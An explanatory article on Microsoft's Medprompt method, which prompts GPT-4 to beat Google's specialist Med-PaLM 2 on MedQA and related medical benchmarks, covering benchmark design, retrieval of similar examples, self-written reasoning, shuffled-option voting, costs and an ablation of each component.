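# How GPT-4 with engineered prompts overtook specialist medical models on licensing-exam questions

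## Which models were competing, and on what exam?

In November 2023, researchers at Microsoft reported that GPT-4, OpenAI's general-purpose language model, correctly answered 90.2% of a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, using a prompting method called Medprompt. The previous best score by a model trained for medicine was 86.5%, from Google's Med-PaLM 2.

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word, an ability that also lets it answer questions. Developers can leave it as a generalist or make it a specialist by training it further on text from one field. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues at Microsoft (2023) challenged what they called "a prevalent assumption" that a generalist cannot match a specialist without intensive training of this kind. How much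 their result counts against that assumption depends on the questions in the test and how each model was built.

### The exam and the question sets

The United States Medical Licensing Examination is a three-step exam for medical licensure, sponsored by the Federation of State Medical Boards and the National Board of Medical Examiners. The 2023 comparison used MedQA rather than the exam itself. MedQA is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare systems.

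Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, built MedQA from real and mock exam questions on three exam-preparation sites, Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio. After removing duplicates, they had 12,723 questions in English, which they split into 10,178 for training, 1,272 for development and 1,273 for testing. To comply with fair-use law, they shuffled the answer options and deleted one wrong option at random, which left four. The deletion makes the questions easier. Flan-PaLM, a Google model described below, later scored 67.6% with four options and 62.0% with five. Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022) point out in *Can Large Language Models Reason About Medical Questions?* that MedQA also pools questions from all three Steps of the USMLE. A MedQA percentage therefore measures accuracy on exam-style questions and is not equivalent to a USMLE result.

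Of 100 MedQA questions that Jin and colleagues sampled, 98 described a patient and asked for a conclusion from the case, such as the likeliest diagnosis or the right treatment. Nori and colleagues give a short example. A 22-year-old marathon runner has pain in the right ribs on long runs. Heart and lungs are normal, but right ribs 4 and 5 move abnormally during exhalation. Which muscle would be most useful in correcting this by a direct method: the anterior scalene, the latissimus dorsi, the pectoralis minor or the quadratus lumborum? The answer is the pectoralis minor, the only one of the four that originates on the third to fifth ribs. A candidate has to recognize that the problem is anatomical and then recall where the muscle attaches. Most MedQA questions are longer than this one, and the average is about 117 words.

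In December 2022, a Google team combined MedQA and six other datasets into a suite called MultiMedQA, described in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2022). Three of the datasets contain health questions from the public that call for written answers, which human raters have to judge. The other four are multiple-choice. One of these is MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, from which MultiMedQA takes six medical or biological subjects. Comparisons usually list nine results, one for each of those six subjects and one for each of the other three multiple-choice datasets.

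| Question set | Questions | Content |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US part) | 1,273 | USMLE-style cases, four options |
| MedMCQA | 4,183 | Indian medical entrance exams, four options |
| PubMedQA | 500 | Yes, no or maybe, given a research abstract |
| MMLU professional medicine | 272 | Four options |
| MMLU clinical knowledge | 265 | Four options |
| MMLU college medicine | 173 | Four options |
| MMLU college biology | 144 | Four options |
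| MMLU anatomy | 135 | Four options |
| MMLU medical genetics | 100 | Four options |

MedMCQA is by far the largest, with about 194,000 questions in 21 subjects (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022). *Medmarks* (2026), a recent suite of medical benchmarks, still includes it. The questions are about 13 words each. The 4,183 questions in the table are the development set, which researchers use by convention.

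Small differences between the top scores on PubMedQA mean little. A single human rater scores 78.0% on it, and Google's researchers attribute most of strong models' remaining errors to noise in the answer key.

The MMLU subject tests are small. In medical genetics, one question is worth a percentage point, and *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2025) gives a 95% confidence interval of 84.8% to 96.5% for Med-PaLM 2's score of 92.0%. Med-PaLM 2's MedQA score of 86.5% is more precise, with an interval of 84.5% to 88.3%, and the gap between 86.5% and 90.2% on that test amounts to about 47 questions.

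### Ways of putting a question to a model

Researchers can try to improve an existing model's answers by fine-tuning it or by changing its prompt. Fine-tuning trains the model further on example questions, adjusting its weights (the numbers, also called parameters, that determine its output) so that its answers come closer to the correct ones. Prompting changes only the text given to the model.

The simplest prompt, called zero-shot, gives the model the question and the answer options without any worked examples. Liévin and colleagues ended theirs with the words "among A through D, the answer is" and let the model complete the sentence. A few-shot prompt puts a few solved questions before the new one. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues chose these examples with a panel of clinicians, using five for MedQA and three for PubMedQA, because its abstracts take up room in the prompt.

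Chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes out before answering. In a few-shot prompt that uses chain of thought, each solved example includes its reasoning, and the model follows the same pattern. Without examples, a cue such as "Let's think step by step" can be enough to elicit the reasoning.

Self-consistency voting builds on chain-of-thought prompting. The researchers run the same prompt several times, with some randomness so that the chains of thought differ, and take the most frequent final answer. The estimated probability of an answer is the share of runs that end in it. If 7 of 11 runs end in option C, the estimate for C is 7/11, or about 64%, and C is chosen.

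These choices can change a model's score by several points without any change to its weights. With five plain examples, Flan-PaLM scored 60.3% on MedQA. Adding chains of thought left the score unchanged, but a vote over 11 of them raised it to 67.6%. On PubMedQA, however, voting lowered the score from 79.0% to 75.2%. Agreement between runs also helps identify which answers are more likely to be correct. When Singhal and colleagues used 41 runs per question and withheld answers on the 45% of questions with the weakest agreement, accuracy on the rest reached 82.5%.

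### Why specialist training was the default

Until late 2022, the evidence favored specialist models. The leading systems were small by later standards, and training a small model on biomedical text devotes its limited capacity to the relevant subject. The main source was PubMed, which *Merging Clinical Knowledge into Large Language Models for Medical Research and Applications* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes as a collection of more than 36 million citations and abstracts. PubMedBERT is named after it. BioGPT, another specialist model, held the best PubMedQA result at 78.2%, and PubMedGPT, trained only on biomedical abstracts and papers, led on MedQA.

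At first, biomedical models had little advantage over general ones on MedQA. In the first experiments, in 2020, the best system was BioBERT-Large, a biomedical model, at 36.7%. RoBERTa-Large, a general model, scored 35.0%, and a keyword search through medical textbooks scored 36.1%. Random guessing would score 25%. Among the smaller models, the general BERT scored 34.3% and its biomedical descendant, BioBERT, scored 34.1%.

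Two years later the picture was clearer. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues compiled the leading MedQA scores as of December 2022:

| Model | Parameters | Main training text | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | General | 33.3% |
| PubMedBERT | 100 million | Biomedical | 38.1% |
| Galactica | 120 billion | Scientific | 44.4% |
| BioLinkBERT | 340 million | Biomedical | 45.1% |
| DRAGON | 360 million | Biomedical | 47.5% |
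| PubMedGPT | 2.7 billion | Biomedical | 50.3% |
| Flan-PaLM | 540 billion | General | 67.6% |

GPT-Neo and PubMedGPT are the closest to a controlled comparison here. They have the same number of parameters, and PubMedGPT, the biomedical model, scored 17 points higher. It also beat Galactica, a model more than forty times its size that Meta had trained on scientific literature in general. Without the table's last row, these results would suggest that training on medical text improves scores more than scale does.

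The last row shows the opposite result. Flan-PaLM, a general-purpose model, beat PubMedGPT by 17.3 points with 200 times as many parameters and a good prompt. Google first trained its predecessor, PaLM, on 780 billion tokens (words and fragments of words) of web pages, books, Wikipedia, code, news and social media conversations. It then fine-tuned PaLM on a wide range of tasks phrased as instructions to produce Flan-PaLM. According to Nori and colleagues, that fine-tuning included parts of the medical benchmarks. The effect on MedQA still looks small. Given five examples, PaLM scored 58.9% before fine-tuning and 60.3% after it.

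### How Google made Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2

The Google team's generalist model, Flan-PaLM, scored above the usual 60% pass mark, but the team still saw a reason to specialize it in its written answers to consumer health questions. Clinicians judged that only 61.9% of those answers agreed with scientific consensus, compared with 92.9% of the answers that other clinicians wrote.

The remedy, Med-PaLM, was produced by a very light form of training. Five clinicians wrote example answers to health questions and discarded those they thought poor, which left 40. The team froze all 540 billion parameters of Flan-PaLM and put a prefix of 100 slots in front of every prompt. The slots held numbers instead of words, 1.84 million in all, and training adjusted only those numbers. Agreement with consensus rose to 92.6%, although the share of answers with wrong or inappropriate content also rose slightly,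 from 16.1% to 18.7%.

The same technique did not improve results on the exam questions. In a preliminary trial, the team trained a prefix for the multiple-choice sets and scored 67.2% on MedQA, compared with 67.6% for Flan-PaLM without it. Published accounts often give 67.2% as Med-PaLM's score and credit Med-PaLM with being the first to pass, as Google Research does on its own page. Flan-PaLM, the general-purpose model on which Med-PaLM was built, deserves at least as much of the credit.

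Med-PaLM 2 followed in March 2023 and involved far more training. In *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023) started from PaLM 2, Google's newer and stronger general-purpose model, and this time fine-tuned the model's weights. The training mixture contained 10,178 MedQA questions, 182,822 MedMCQA questions and 64 examples of long written answers. They weighted the mixture so that each exam set made up 37.5% and the written answers 25%. Training therefore drew on any one written answer about a hundred times as often as on any one MedQA question. The exam questions came from the training portions of the same datasets that supplied the test, so Med-PaLM 2 specialized in this kind of question as well as in medicine.

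The team paired the model with a new prompting method, ensemble refinement, which works in three steps:

1. The model receives the question with a few worked examples and writes 11 separate drafts, each with a chain of thought and an answer.
2. All 11 drafts go back into the prompt along with the question, and the model writes a revised explanation and answer. It does this 33 times.
3. The most frequent answer among the 33 revisions is the final one.

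Plain voting counts the drafts' answers and ignores the reasoning behind them. In ensemble refinement, the model sees that reasoning when it revises, so a sound argument found in a minority of drafts can still prevail. The method requires 44 runs of the model for each question.

On MedQA, the fine-tuned model intended for general medical use scored 79.7% with ordinary few-shot prompting, 83.7% with chain of thought and an 11-way vote, and 85.4% with ensemble refinement. The more elaborate prompting thus added 5.7 points to the specialist model's score. The record 86.5% came from another version, which the team had fine-tuned on MedQA alone and had not prepared for consumers' questions. Singhal and colleagues repeat both figures in the 2025 journal article.

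### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4

Much less is public about GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, the same month Google announced Med-PaLM 2. *The Breakthrough of Large Language Models Release for Medical Applications*, a review of that year's models, describes GPT-4's training data as a combination of public and licensed datasets. OpenAI then trained the model further using human judgments of its answers. OpenAI did not publish the model's size, but the review repeats an unconfirmed report that it consists of eight linked models with 220 billion parameters each.

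OpenAI did not publish a list of the texts used to train GPT-4. They may include medical journals, textbooks and exam-preparation sites, and it would be surprising if internet-scale training data contained none of these. Calling GPT-4 a generalist therefore means only that nobody is known to have trained it further for medicine. Google's researchers could search PaLM 2's training data for the test questions, but they note in the 2025 article that they could not do the same for GPT-4. Outsiders could still measure its performance, and with five fixed examples in the prompt it had already scored 81.4% on MedQA in March 2023.

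## How does the prompting method work, step by step?

GPT-4 scored 81.4% in March 2023 with a prompt that contained the same five solved questions for every test question. Medprompt also uses five solved examples, but a search picks a new set for each test question, and GPT-4 writes the reasoning in them. GPT-4 then answers the test question five times, with the options in a different order each time.

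The algorithm of Nori and colleagues has a preparation stage, which runs once, and an answering stage, which runs for every test question.

Preparation, for each question in the training set:

1. Convert the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. Have GPT-4 write a chain of thought and choose an answer.
3. If the answer matches the answer key, store the question with its embedding, chain of thought and answer. If not, discard it.

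Answering, for each test question:

4. Convert the test question into an embedding with the same embedding model.
5. Find the five stored questions whose embeddings are closest to it.
6. Build a prompt from those five questions, with their chains of thought and answers, and put the test question at the end.
7. Run GPT-4 five times, shuffling the test question's options before each run.
8. Translate each chosen letter back into the option it stood for, and return the most frequent option.

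### Writing and filtering the examples

In step 2, GPT-4 fills in a template consisting of the question and its options, then an explanation, then the words "Therefore, the answer is" followed by a letter. The fixed ending lets a program extract the letter and compare it with the answer key. Nori and colleagues also shuffled the options of each training question several times and had GPT-4 write a chain of thought for each version.

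Their paper describes this step in two ways. In the algorithm, GPT-4 answers without seeing the answer key, which is used only to check the result. Elsewhere, GPT-4 receives each question with its correct answer and writes an explanation to fit. In that case the check in step 3 would remove very little, because a model that already has the answer can justify it whether or not it could have solved the problem. The algorithm is probably the accurate account, since *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by much of the same team, again describes removing questions for which GPT-4's explanation disagreed with the key.

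The filter's weakness is that it checks only the answer letter, not the reasoning, so even a blind guess passes one time in four. Liévin and colleagues had a medical expert on their team read 50 chains of thought that InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, had written for USMLE-style questions. Sixteen ended in the correct answer, but two of those contained a faulty reasoning step and four showed wrong or insufficient medical knowledge. All 16 would have passed Medprompt's filter. GPT-4 is a much stronger model and presumably makes fewer such errors, but Nori and colleagues acknowledge the problem without measuring how often it occurs.

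The filter also favors questions that GPT-4 can already answer. If GPT-4 does about as well on the training questions as it did on the test with five fixed examples, roughly 8,300 of MedQA's 10,178 training questions remain after a single attempt at each. The hardest questions are the most likely to be removed, though their worked solutions might be the most useful.

### Why use the model's own reasoning?

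In Medprompt, GPT-4 writes the chains of thought used in the prompt, whereas people wrote the ones for Med-PaLM 2. This saves money because no clinician is needed at this stage, and GPT-4 also scored higher with its own chains than with those from Med-PaLM 2.

On the question about the marathon runner with rib pain, the expert's chain of thought goes almost straight to where the pectoralis minor attaches. GPT-4's chain starts with the muscles that normally move the ribs during exhalation, states that the main one is not among the options, and then works out how the pectoralis minor could pull on the ribs when the shoulder blade is fixed. It is longer and spells out steps that a physician would skip.

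Nori and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's chains may work better because they suit the model's own strengths and limitations, or because the experts' chains may contain assumptions that don't hold for every question. They did not test either explanation. A simpler possibility is that GPT-4's chains help because they are longer. A longer example encourages a longer answer, and the 2024 paper describes chain of thought as a way of using more computation on each answer.

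Written reasoning does not help every model, however. When Liévin and colleagues asked InstructGPT to reason step by step without examples, its MedQA score hardly changed (46.1% on average, against 46.0% for a direct answer), and its PubMedQA score fell from 73.2% to 59.9%. In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) found that asking for an explanation before the answer lowered InstructGPT's accuracy on all five of their non-medical question sets but raised GPT-4's on four. Medprompt depends on a model that is already good enough to benefit from its own explanations.

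### Finding similar questions

Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Nori and colleagues used a small OpenAI model, text-embedding-ada-002, to produce them, and measured how far apart two questions are by cosine distance:

distance(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a and b are the two embeddings, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and ‖a‖ and ‖b‖ are their lengths. Real embeddings have many more entries than the two used in these examples. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum of products is 24 and each length is 5, so the distance is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), the sum is 0 and the distance is 1. The distance depends only on direction, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) are at distance 0.

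If the same five examples are used for every test question, they can't cover all of medicine. A solved case of heart failure is little help with a question about a rash. Examples on the same subject as the question can add relevant facts to the prompt and show which findings distinguish the likely answers. Nori and colleagues (2024) classify matching examples to the question as retrieval-augmented generation, the practice of looking up relevant material and adding it to the prompt.

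The search uses the same kind of data as fine-tuning but doesn't change the model's parameters. Medprompt does draw on the benchmark's own training questions, which affects how far GPT-4 can be considered a generalist model with no adaptation to the task.

Similarity in meaning is only a proxy for how useful an example will be. Two patients can have nearly the same symptoms but different diseases, so an example that resembles the test question on the surface may steer the model toward the wrong answer.

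### An invented question, from retrieval to vote

The question, the examples and the answers in this illustration are all inventions.

A 61-year-old man who had his whole stomach removed four years ago complains of tiredness and numb feet. A blood test shows anemia with unusually large red cells. Which deficiency is the most likely cause: (A) folate, (B) iron, (C) vitamin B12 or (D) thiamine?

The answer is vitamin B12. The body needs a protein made by the stomach to absorb it. Folate is the tempting wrong answer. A lack of folate also enlarges red cells, but it does not usually cause numbness.

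Suppose that the search returns these five training questions:

- a woman whose immune system has damaged her stomach lining, with anemia (vitamin B12)
- a strict vegan with tingling feet (vitamin B12)
- a man who has lost the end of his small intestine (vitamin B12)
- a heavy drinker with large red cells and normal sensation (folate)
- a woman with small red cells after weight-loss surgery (iron)

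The heavy drinker's case may be the most useful, even though its answer is different. In its chain of thought, GPT-4 has already explained that nerve symptoms separate a lack of vitamin B12 from a lack of folate. The five cases go into the prompt with their reasoning, the new question follows, and GPT-4 answers it five times:

| Run | A | B | C | D | Letter chosen | Option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
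| 1 | Iron | Vitamin B12 | Thiamine | Folate | B | Vitamin B12 |
| 2 | Vitamin B12 | Folate | Iron | Thiamine | A | Vitamin B12 |
| 3 | Folate | Thiamine | Vitamin B12 | Iron | A | Folate |
| 4 | Thiamine | Iron | Folate | Vitamin B12 | D | Vitamin B12 |
| 5 | Folate | Vitamin B12 | Iron | Thiamine | B | Vitamin B12 |

Medprompt counts votes by option rather than by letter, because the letters stood for different options in different runs. Vitamin B12 gets four votes and folate gets one. Vitamin B12 was option C in the original order, so Medprompt returns C, even though GPT-4 chose A twice, B twice and D once in the five runs.

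Five votes over four options can also end in a tie, for example 2–2–1. The published algorithm returns "the most common element" and has no rule for breaking ties.

### What shuffling the options does

In run 3 of the illustration, the wrong answer was also the first option on the list. That may be chance, or it may be position bias, a tendency to choose an option because of its position in the list. Without shuffling, folate would have been option A in all five runs, and any bias toward the first option would have favored it every time. Shuffling spreads that bias across different options.

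*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives a clear example of the bias. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, was asked which type of energy a radiator gives off, with heat, light, solar and electrical as the options. It answered A in all four orders that the researchers tried, so it was right only when A was heat. A vote over the four orders would be a tie, with one vote for each option. Shuffling can cancel out a preference for a position, but the vote then produces an answer only if the model favors one for some other reason.

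Specialist training does not eliminate a model's bias toward certain answer options. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026), a medical language model with a few plain examples in its prompt chose A for 76% of questions, although A was correct for only 32.2%.

GPT-4's bias is milder. To find its limits, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka used the answer key to look for the best and worst order of options for each question. On a set of logic puzzles, GPT-4 scored 92.3% with the original orders, and could have scored anywhere from about 84% to 97% with others. On abstract algebra, it scored 57%, with a possible range of 27% to 80%. No random shuffle would produce these extremes. The researchers conjecture that order matters mainly when a model is uncertain between two or three options. In over 94% of the cases where order changed the answer, the models answered yes when asked whether more than one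 option was highly probable.

Shuffling the options affects average accuracy much less. In *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025), it changed accuracy by under one percentage point for two models across six medical question sets. But a steady average can hide many changed answers. On questions from the US law school admission test, the small models in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) changed 25% to 30% of their answers when the options moved, with about as many changes for the better as for the worse. The strongest models changed between 0.5% and 6.2%. Changes that cancel out suggest uncertainty more than a bias toward one position, and a vote can help with uncertainty too.

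The order of the answer options still affects some recent models' scores. On M-ARC, a small medical reasoning set, *Medmarks* found a gap of 11 points between the best and worst runs of xAI's Grok 4 when the options changed order, compared with 2 points when they stayed in place.

Five random shuffles cancel position bias only roughly. Any given one of the four options has a (3/4)⁵, or about 24%, chance of never coming first. Rotating the options so that each appears in each position equally often would balance them exactly, but the number of runs would have to be a multiple of four.

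The second purpose of shuffling is to vary the chains of thought, because a vote among five near-copies is little better than a single answer. Ordinary self-consistency voting relies on randomness alone for this variety. Nori and colleagues add shuffling because a new order can start the model on a different line of reasoning.

### What a vote of five can do

The simplest case is a question with two possible answers and runs that are independent of one another. If each run is right with probability p, the chance that at least three of five are right is

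10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

| Chance that one run is right | Chance that a majority of five is right |
|---|---|
| 30% | 16% |
| 40% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 90% | 99% |

Voting makes the model more accurate on questions it usually gets right and less accurate on questions it usually gets wrong. If a single run has a 60% chance of being correct, the vote raises that to 68%, while a 40% chance falls to 32%. More runs strengthen the effect, so with 11 runs, 60% becomes 75%.

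These percentages apply to a single question, and a benchmark mixes easy questions with hard ones. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% on the other half. Its average for single runs is 60%, as in the table. Voting raises accuracy on the first half to 99% but lowers it on the second half to 16%, so the average falls to 58%. If two models have the same single-run score, voting can therefore raise one score and lower the other.

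*Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) makes this precise. Voting changes nothing if a model gets the same 60% of questions right and the same 40% wrong on every run, but it gives the full gain in the table if the model has a 60% chance on every question. Most models fall somewhere in between, and two runs per question are enough to set limits on the gain. For questions with two answers, a vote of three is certain to beat a single run only if, across pairs of runs, exactly one is right more than twice as often as both are wrong.

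Medprompt's five runs are likely to make correlated errors because they all use the same weights and the same five examples. If GPT-4 lacks a fact, or if a retrieved example misleads it, the same mistake is likely to appear in most of the runs. Shuffling the answer options removes only one shared cause of error.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) shows that voting can raise a model's average accuracy while making it less likely to answer most questions correctly. Two small models answered 198 graduate-level science questions 64 times each. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% but lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions. For Meta's Llama-3-8B, the average rose from 27.3% to 31.3%, but the chance of a right answer fell on 65.7% of the questions. The averages rose because accuracy improved a great deal on a minority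 of questions. Voting should do the most damage when a model is usually wrong, as these two were. GPT-4 answered about four in five MedQA questions correctly before any voting, so voting should help on far more of its questions.

Voting also works better with four options than the table suggests, because the right answer needs only more votes than any other option, and wrong votes can split. If each run picks the right option 40% of the time and each of the three wrong ones 20% of the time, the most common answer across five runs is right about 51% of the time, with ties broken at random. With two options, 40% accuracy per run fell to 32% after voting. Voting can still fail when most of the errors fall on one attractive wrong answer, like folate in the illustration, and exam writers try to include such answers.

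### How many calls does it take?

Medprompt makes 5 model calls per question, compared with 44 for Med-PaLM 2's ensemble refinement. Over the 1,273 test questions in MedQA, the totals are 6,365 and 56,012. Medprompt's calls can also run at the same time, whereas the second stage of ensemble refinement has to wait for the drafts from the first.

The comparison leaves out preparation, in which GPT-4 has to attempt each of the 10,178 training questions at least once. This takes more calls than the whole test. Counting these, Medprompt needs at least 16,543 calls for MedQA, or 13 per test question. It saves 39 calls on each question it answers, so it makes up for the preparation after about 261 questions. Med-PaLM 2 also needed one-off preparation, since Google had to fine-tune the model. *The Power of Prompting*, Microsoft's summary for general readers, presents the expense of fine-tuning as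 a main argument for Medprompt, especially for small and medium-sized organizations.

The number of calls is also an imperfect measure of cost, because providers charge by the amount of text, and every Medprompt call includes five worked examples and produces a chain of thought. Nori and colleagues later priced a full run of the MedQA test on GPT-4o, a cheaper successor to GPT-4, at October 2024 rates. The run cost about $5 (roughly 0.4 cents per question) with ordinary few-shot prompting and about $50 (roughly 4 cents per question) with Medprompt. Medprompt was still economical compared with ensemble refinement.

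### What would change for open-ended answers?

Questions about real patients don't come with four answer options. Medprompt's retrieval and self-written reasoning would carry over to open-ended questions without much trouble, but three other parts depend on the multiple-choice format. The filter checks the model's chosen letter against an answer key, the shuffle reorders the answer options, and the vote can only group answers that match exactly.

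Nori and colleagues suggest two replacements for the vote but tested neither. One is to convert the five written answers into embeddings and return the answer closest to all the others. The other is to put all five in a new prompt and ask the model to choose the best, much as ensemble refinement does. The first would favor the most typical answer, which is not always the most accurate. Singhal and colleagues likewise expected ensemble refinement to work for long answers but used it only on multiple-choice questions because of the resources it needs. A new filter would need a way to check whether a written explanation agrees with a reference answer, which is much harder than comparing letters.

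Voting also helps less as the number of possible answers grows. In *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025), 20 voters diagnosed 1,500 clinical cases with more than 100 possible diseases, and a majority vote was only 1.8 points more accurate than the best single model. The paper attributes this to voters seldom agreeing when they have so many answers to choose from. It assumes they pick almost at random, which overstates the problem for a competent model, but the small gain was measured.

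### Where the parts came from

Almost every part of Medprompt existed before November 2023. Jiachang Liu and colleagues studied how to choose similar examples for GPT-3 in 2021. Singhal and colleagues credit chain-of-thought prompting to Jason Wei and colleagues and self-consistency voting to Xuezhi Wang and colleagues, who both published in 2022. STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner, also from 2022, already kept only the reasoning that reached the right answer, but it used that reasoning to fine-tune a model, while Medprompt puts it in a prompt.

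Liévin and colleagues had also applied voting to medical questions by 2022. They sampled 100 chains of thought per question from Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, and took the most frequent answer. This brought Codex to 60.2% on MedQA, just above the usual pass mark. They also noticed that InstructGPT chose some answer letters too often, and suggested shuffling the options as a possible remedy.

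Pezeshkpour and Hruschka came closest to Medprompt in August 2023, three months before it appeared. They put the answer options in ten random orders and took the majority vote of GPT-4's answers, which raised its accuracy by 0 to 2 points on their five question sets. In separate experiments in the same paper, they used embeddings to choose the most similar solved questions as examples.

Nori and colleagues' contribution was to combine these techniques and automate them. Earlier medical prompts relied on examples that people had chosen or written. In Medprompt, a program chooses the examples and GPT-4 writes the explanations, so people contribute only an answer key for the training questions. Nori and colleagues also used the same settings on all nine question sets, while the best published figures for Google's models came from whichever prompting method had worked best on each set. Despite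 Medprompt's name, none of its steps refers to medicine, so the same procedure would produce a prompt for a law exam if given a pool of solved law questions.

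## What did it score, and which parts produced the gain?

GPT-4 with Medprompt scored 90.2% on MedQA and matched or beat Med-PaLM 2's best score on each of the other eight multiple-choice sets. The table compares these results with GPT-4's scores from March 2023. The last column gives Medprompt's lead over Med-PaLM 2 as a number of questions.

| Question set | Med-PaLM 2 (best) | GPT-4, five examples | GPT-4, Medprompt | Lead in questions |
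|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 86.5% | 81.4% | 90.2% | about 47 |
| PubMedQA | 81.8% | 74.4% | 82.0% | 1 |
| MedMCQA | 72.3% | 72.4% | 79.1% | about 284 |
| MMLU clinical knowledge | 88.7% | 86.4% | 95.8% | 19 |
| MMLU medical genetics | 92.0% | 92.0% | 98.0% | 6 |
| MMLU anatomy | 84.4% | 80.0% | 89.6% | 7 |
| MMLU professional medicine | 95.2% | 93.8% | 95.2% | 0 |
| MMLU college biology | 95.8% | 93.8% | 97.9% | 3 |
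| MMLU college medicine | 83.2% | 76.3% | 89.0% | 10 |

The five-example scores come from *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by some of the same researchers. The Medprompt paper's numbers for PubMedQA, college biology and college medicine differ by up to 1.4 points because it lists zero-shot scores for those three under the five-example heading.

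With five plain examples, GPT-4 trailed Med-PaLM 2 on seven of the nine benchmarks and was almost level on the other two. With Medprompt, it led on eight, though its lead on PubMedQA was only one question in 500. On the ninth, professional medicine, both models answered 259 of 272 questions correctly, so Nori and colleagues' statement that it "outperforms all other models on every benchmark" is not quite true.

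These two results are close partly because Google chose its best prompt for each question set. Med-PaLM 2 scored 95.2% in professional medicine with an ordinary five-example prompt, and 81.8% on PubMedQA with a vote among 11 answers. Singhal and colleagues report that it scored 92.3% and 75.0% with ensemble refinement, the method behind most of its other best scores. Against those scores, Medprompt would have led by 8 questions in professional medicine and 35 on PubMedQA.

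### How large is the lead?

GPT-4 with engineered prompts got 9.8% of MedQA questions wrong, compared with 13.5% for Med-PaLM 2. Microsoft's claim of a 27% cut in errors comes from dividing the 3.7-point difference by 13.5.

Some of any such gap is luck, since a different sample of questions would have given slightly different scores. This variation is usually measured by the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For GPT-4's 90.2% on 1,273 questions, the standard error is 0.83 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 1.6 points either way. For Med-PaLM 2's 86.5%, it is 0.96 points. The standard error of the difference is √(0.83² + 0.96²), or 1.27 points, so the 3.7-point lead is nearly three standard errors. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. This calculation treats the scores as independent, but both models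 answered the same questions, and comparing their answers question by question would probably strengthen the evidence for the lead.

By the same calculation, the lead is more than seven standard errors on MedMCQA and about three in clinical knowledge. It is about two in medical genetics and less than that in anatomy, college medicine and college biology, where the question sets are too small to show much individually. Across all six MMLU subjects, GPT-4 with Medprompt answered 1,027 of 1,089 questions correctly and Med-PaLM 2 answered 982, a difference of 45 questions, or more than three standard errors. Medprompt's advantage across the suite was real, but "best on all nine" overstates it.

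### Adding the parts one at a time

To find out where the gain came from, Nori and colleagues started with a bare question and added Medprompt's components in sequence, testing each version on MedQA. They call this an ablation study, a term that more often means removing parts from a finished system. Microsoft gives the score at each step in *The Power of Prompting*:

| Prompt | MedQA | Gain over previous row |
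|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 81.7% | |
| Five random examples | 83.9% | 2.2 points |
| The same, with GPT-4's chains of thought | 87.3% | 3.4 points |
| Similar examples instead of random ones | 88.4% | 1.1 points |
| Vote of five with shuffled options (Medprompt) | 90.2% | 1.8 points |
| 20 examples and a vote of 11 | 90.6% | 0.4 points |

The first two scores are higher than GPT-4's March scores of 78.9% without examples and 81.4% with five, probably because the researchers had moved to a newer version of the model. Medprompt appears to add 8.8 points when compared with the March score of 81.4%, but it adds 6.3 when compared with five random examples in the same series of tests.

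Chains of thought made the largest single contribution. They took GPT-4 past Med-PaLM 2's 86.5% even without the search for similar examples or the vote, but the lead was only about 10 questions, well within the range of chance. The later steps widened it into a clear lead.

The benefit of similar examples is the least certain. The gain of 1.1 points is a net gain of 14 questions, since new examples can make right answers wrong as well as wrong answers right. If more than about 50 answers changed in total, a net gain of 14 would be within two standard errors of zero. The last row shows diminishing returns. Across its 11 runs, the larger version gives GPT-4 a total of 220 worked examples for each test question, almost nine times the 25 in standard Medprompt, and answers about five more of the 1,273 questions correctly.

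In the text of their paper, Nori and colleagues credit the ensemble with 2.2 points, but the score rose only 1.8 points, from 88.4% to 90.2%. They most likely used 90.6% as the endpoint, which is the score of the larger version with 15 extra examples. The 2.2 points would then include the effect of those examples as well as the ensemble.

### How much credit does each part deserve?

The gain credited to each part also depends on the order in which the researchers added the parts. Suppose similar examples and voting would each add 3 points alone, but only 4 together, because they correct some of the same mistakes. Whichever is added first appears to add 3 points, and the other only 1. One remedy is the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages a part's contribution over every possible order. In this example, it would credit each part with 2 points.

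A full calculation of how much each of the three parts contributed requires scores for all eight combinations. Nori and colleagues left that to future work and describe their figures as reasonable approximations. They chose to add the simpler techniques first, so the vote, which came last, could only improve on questions the other parts had left wrong.

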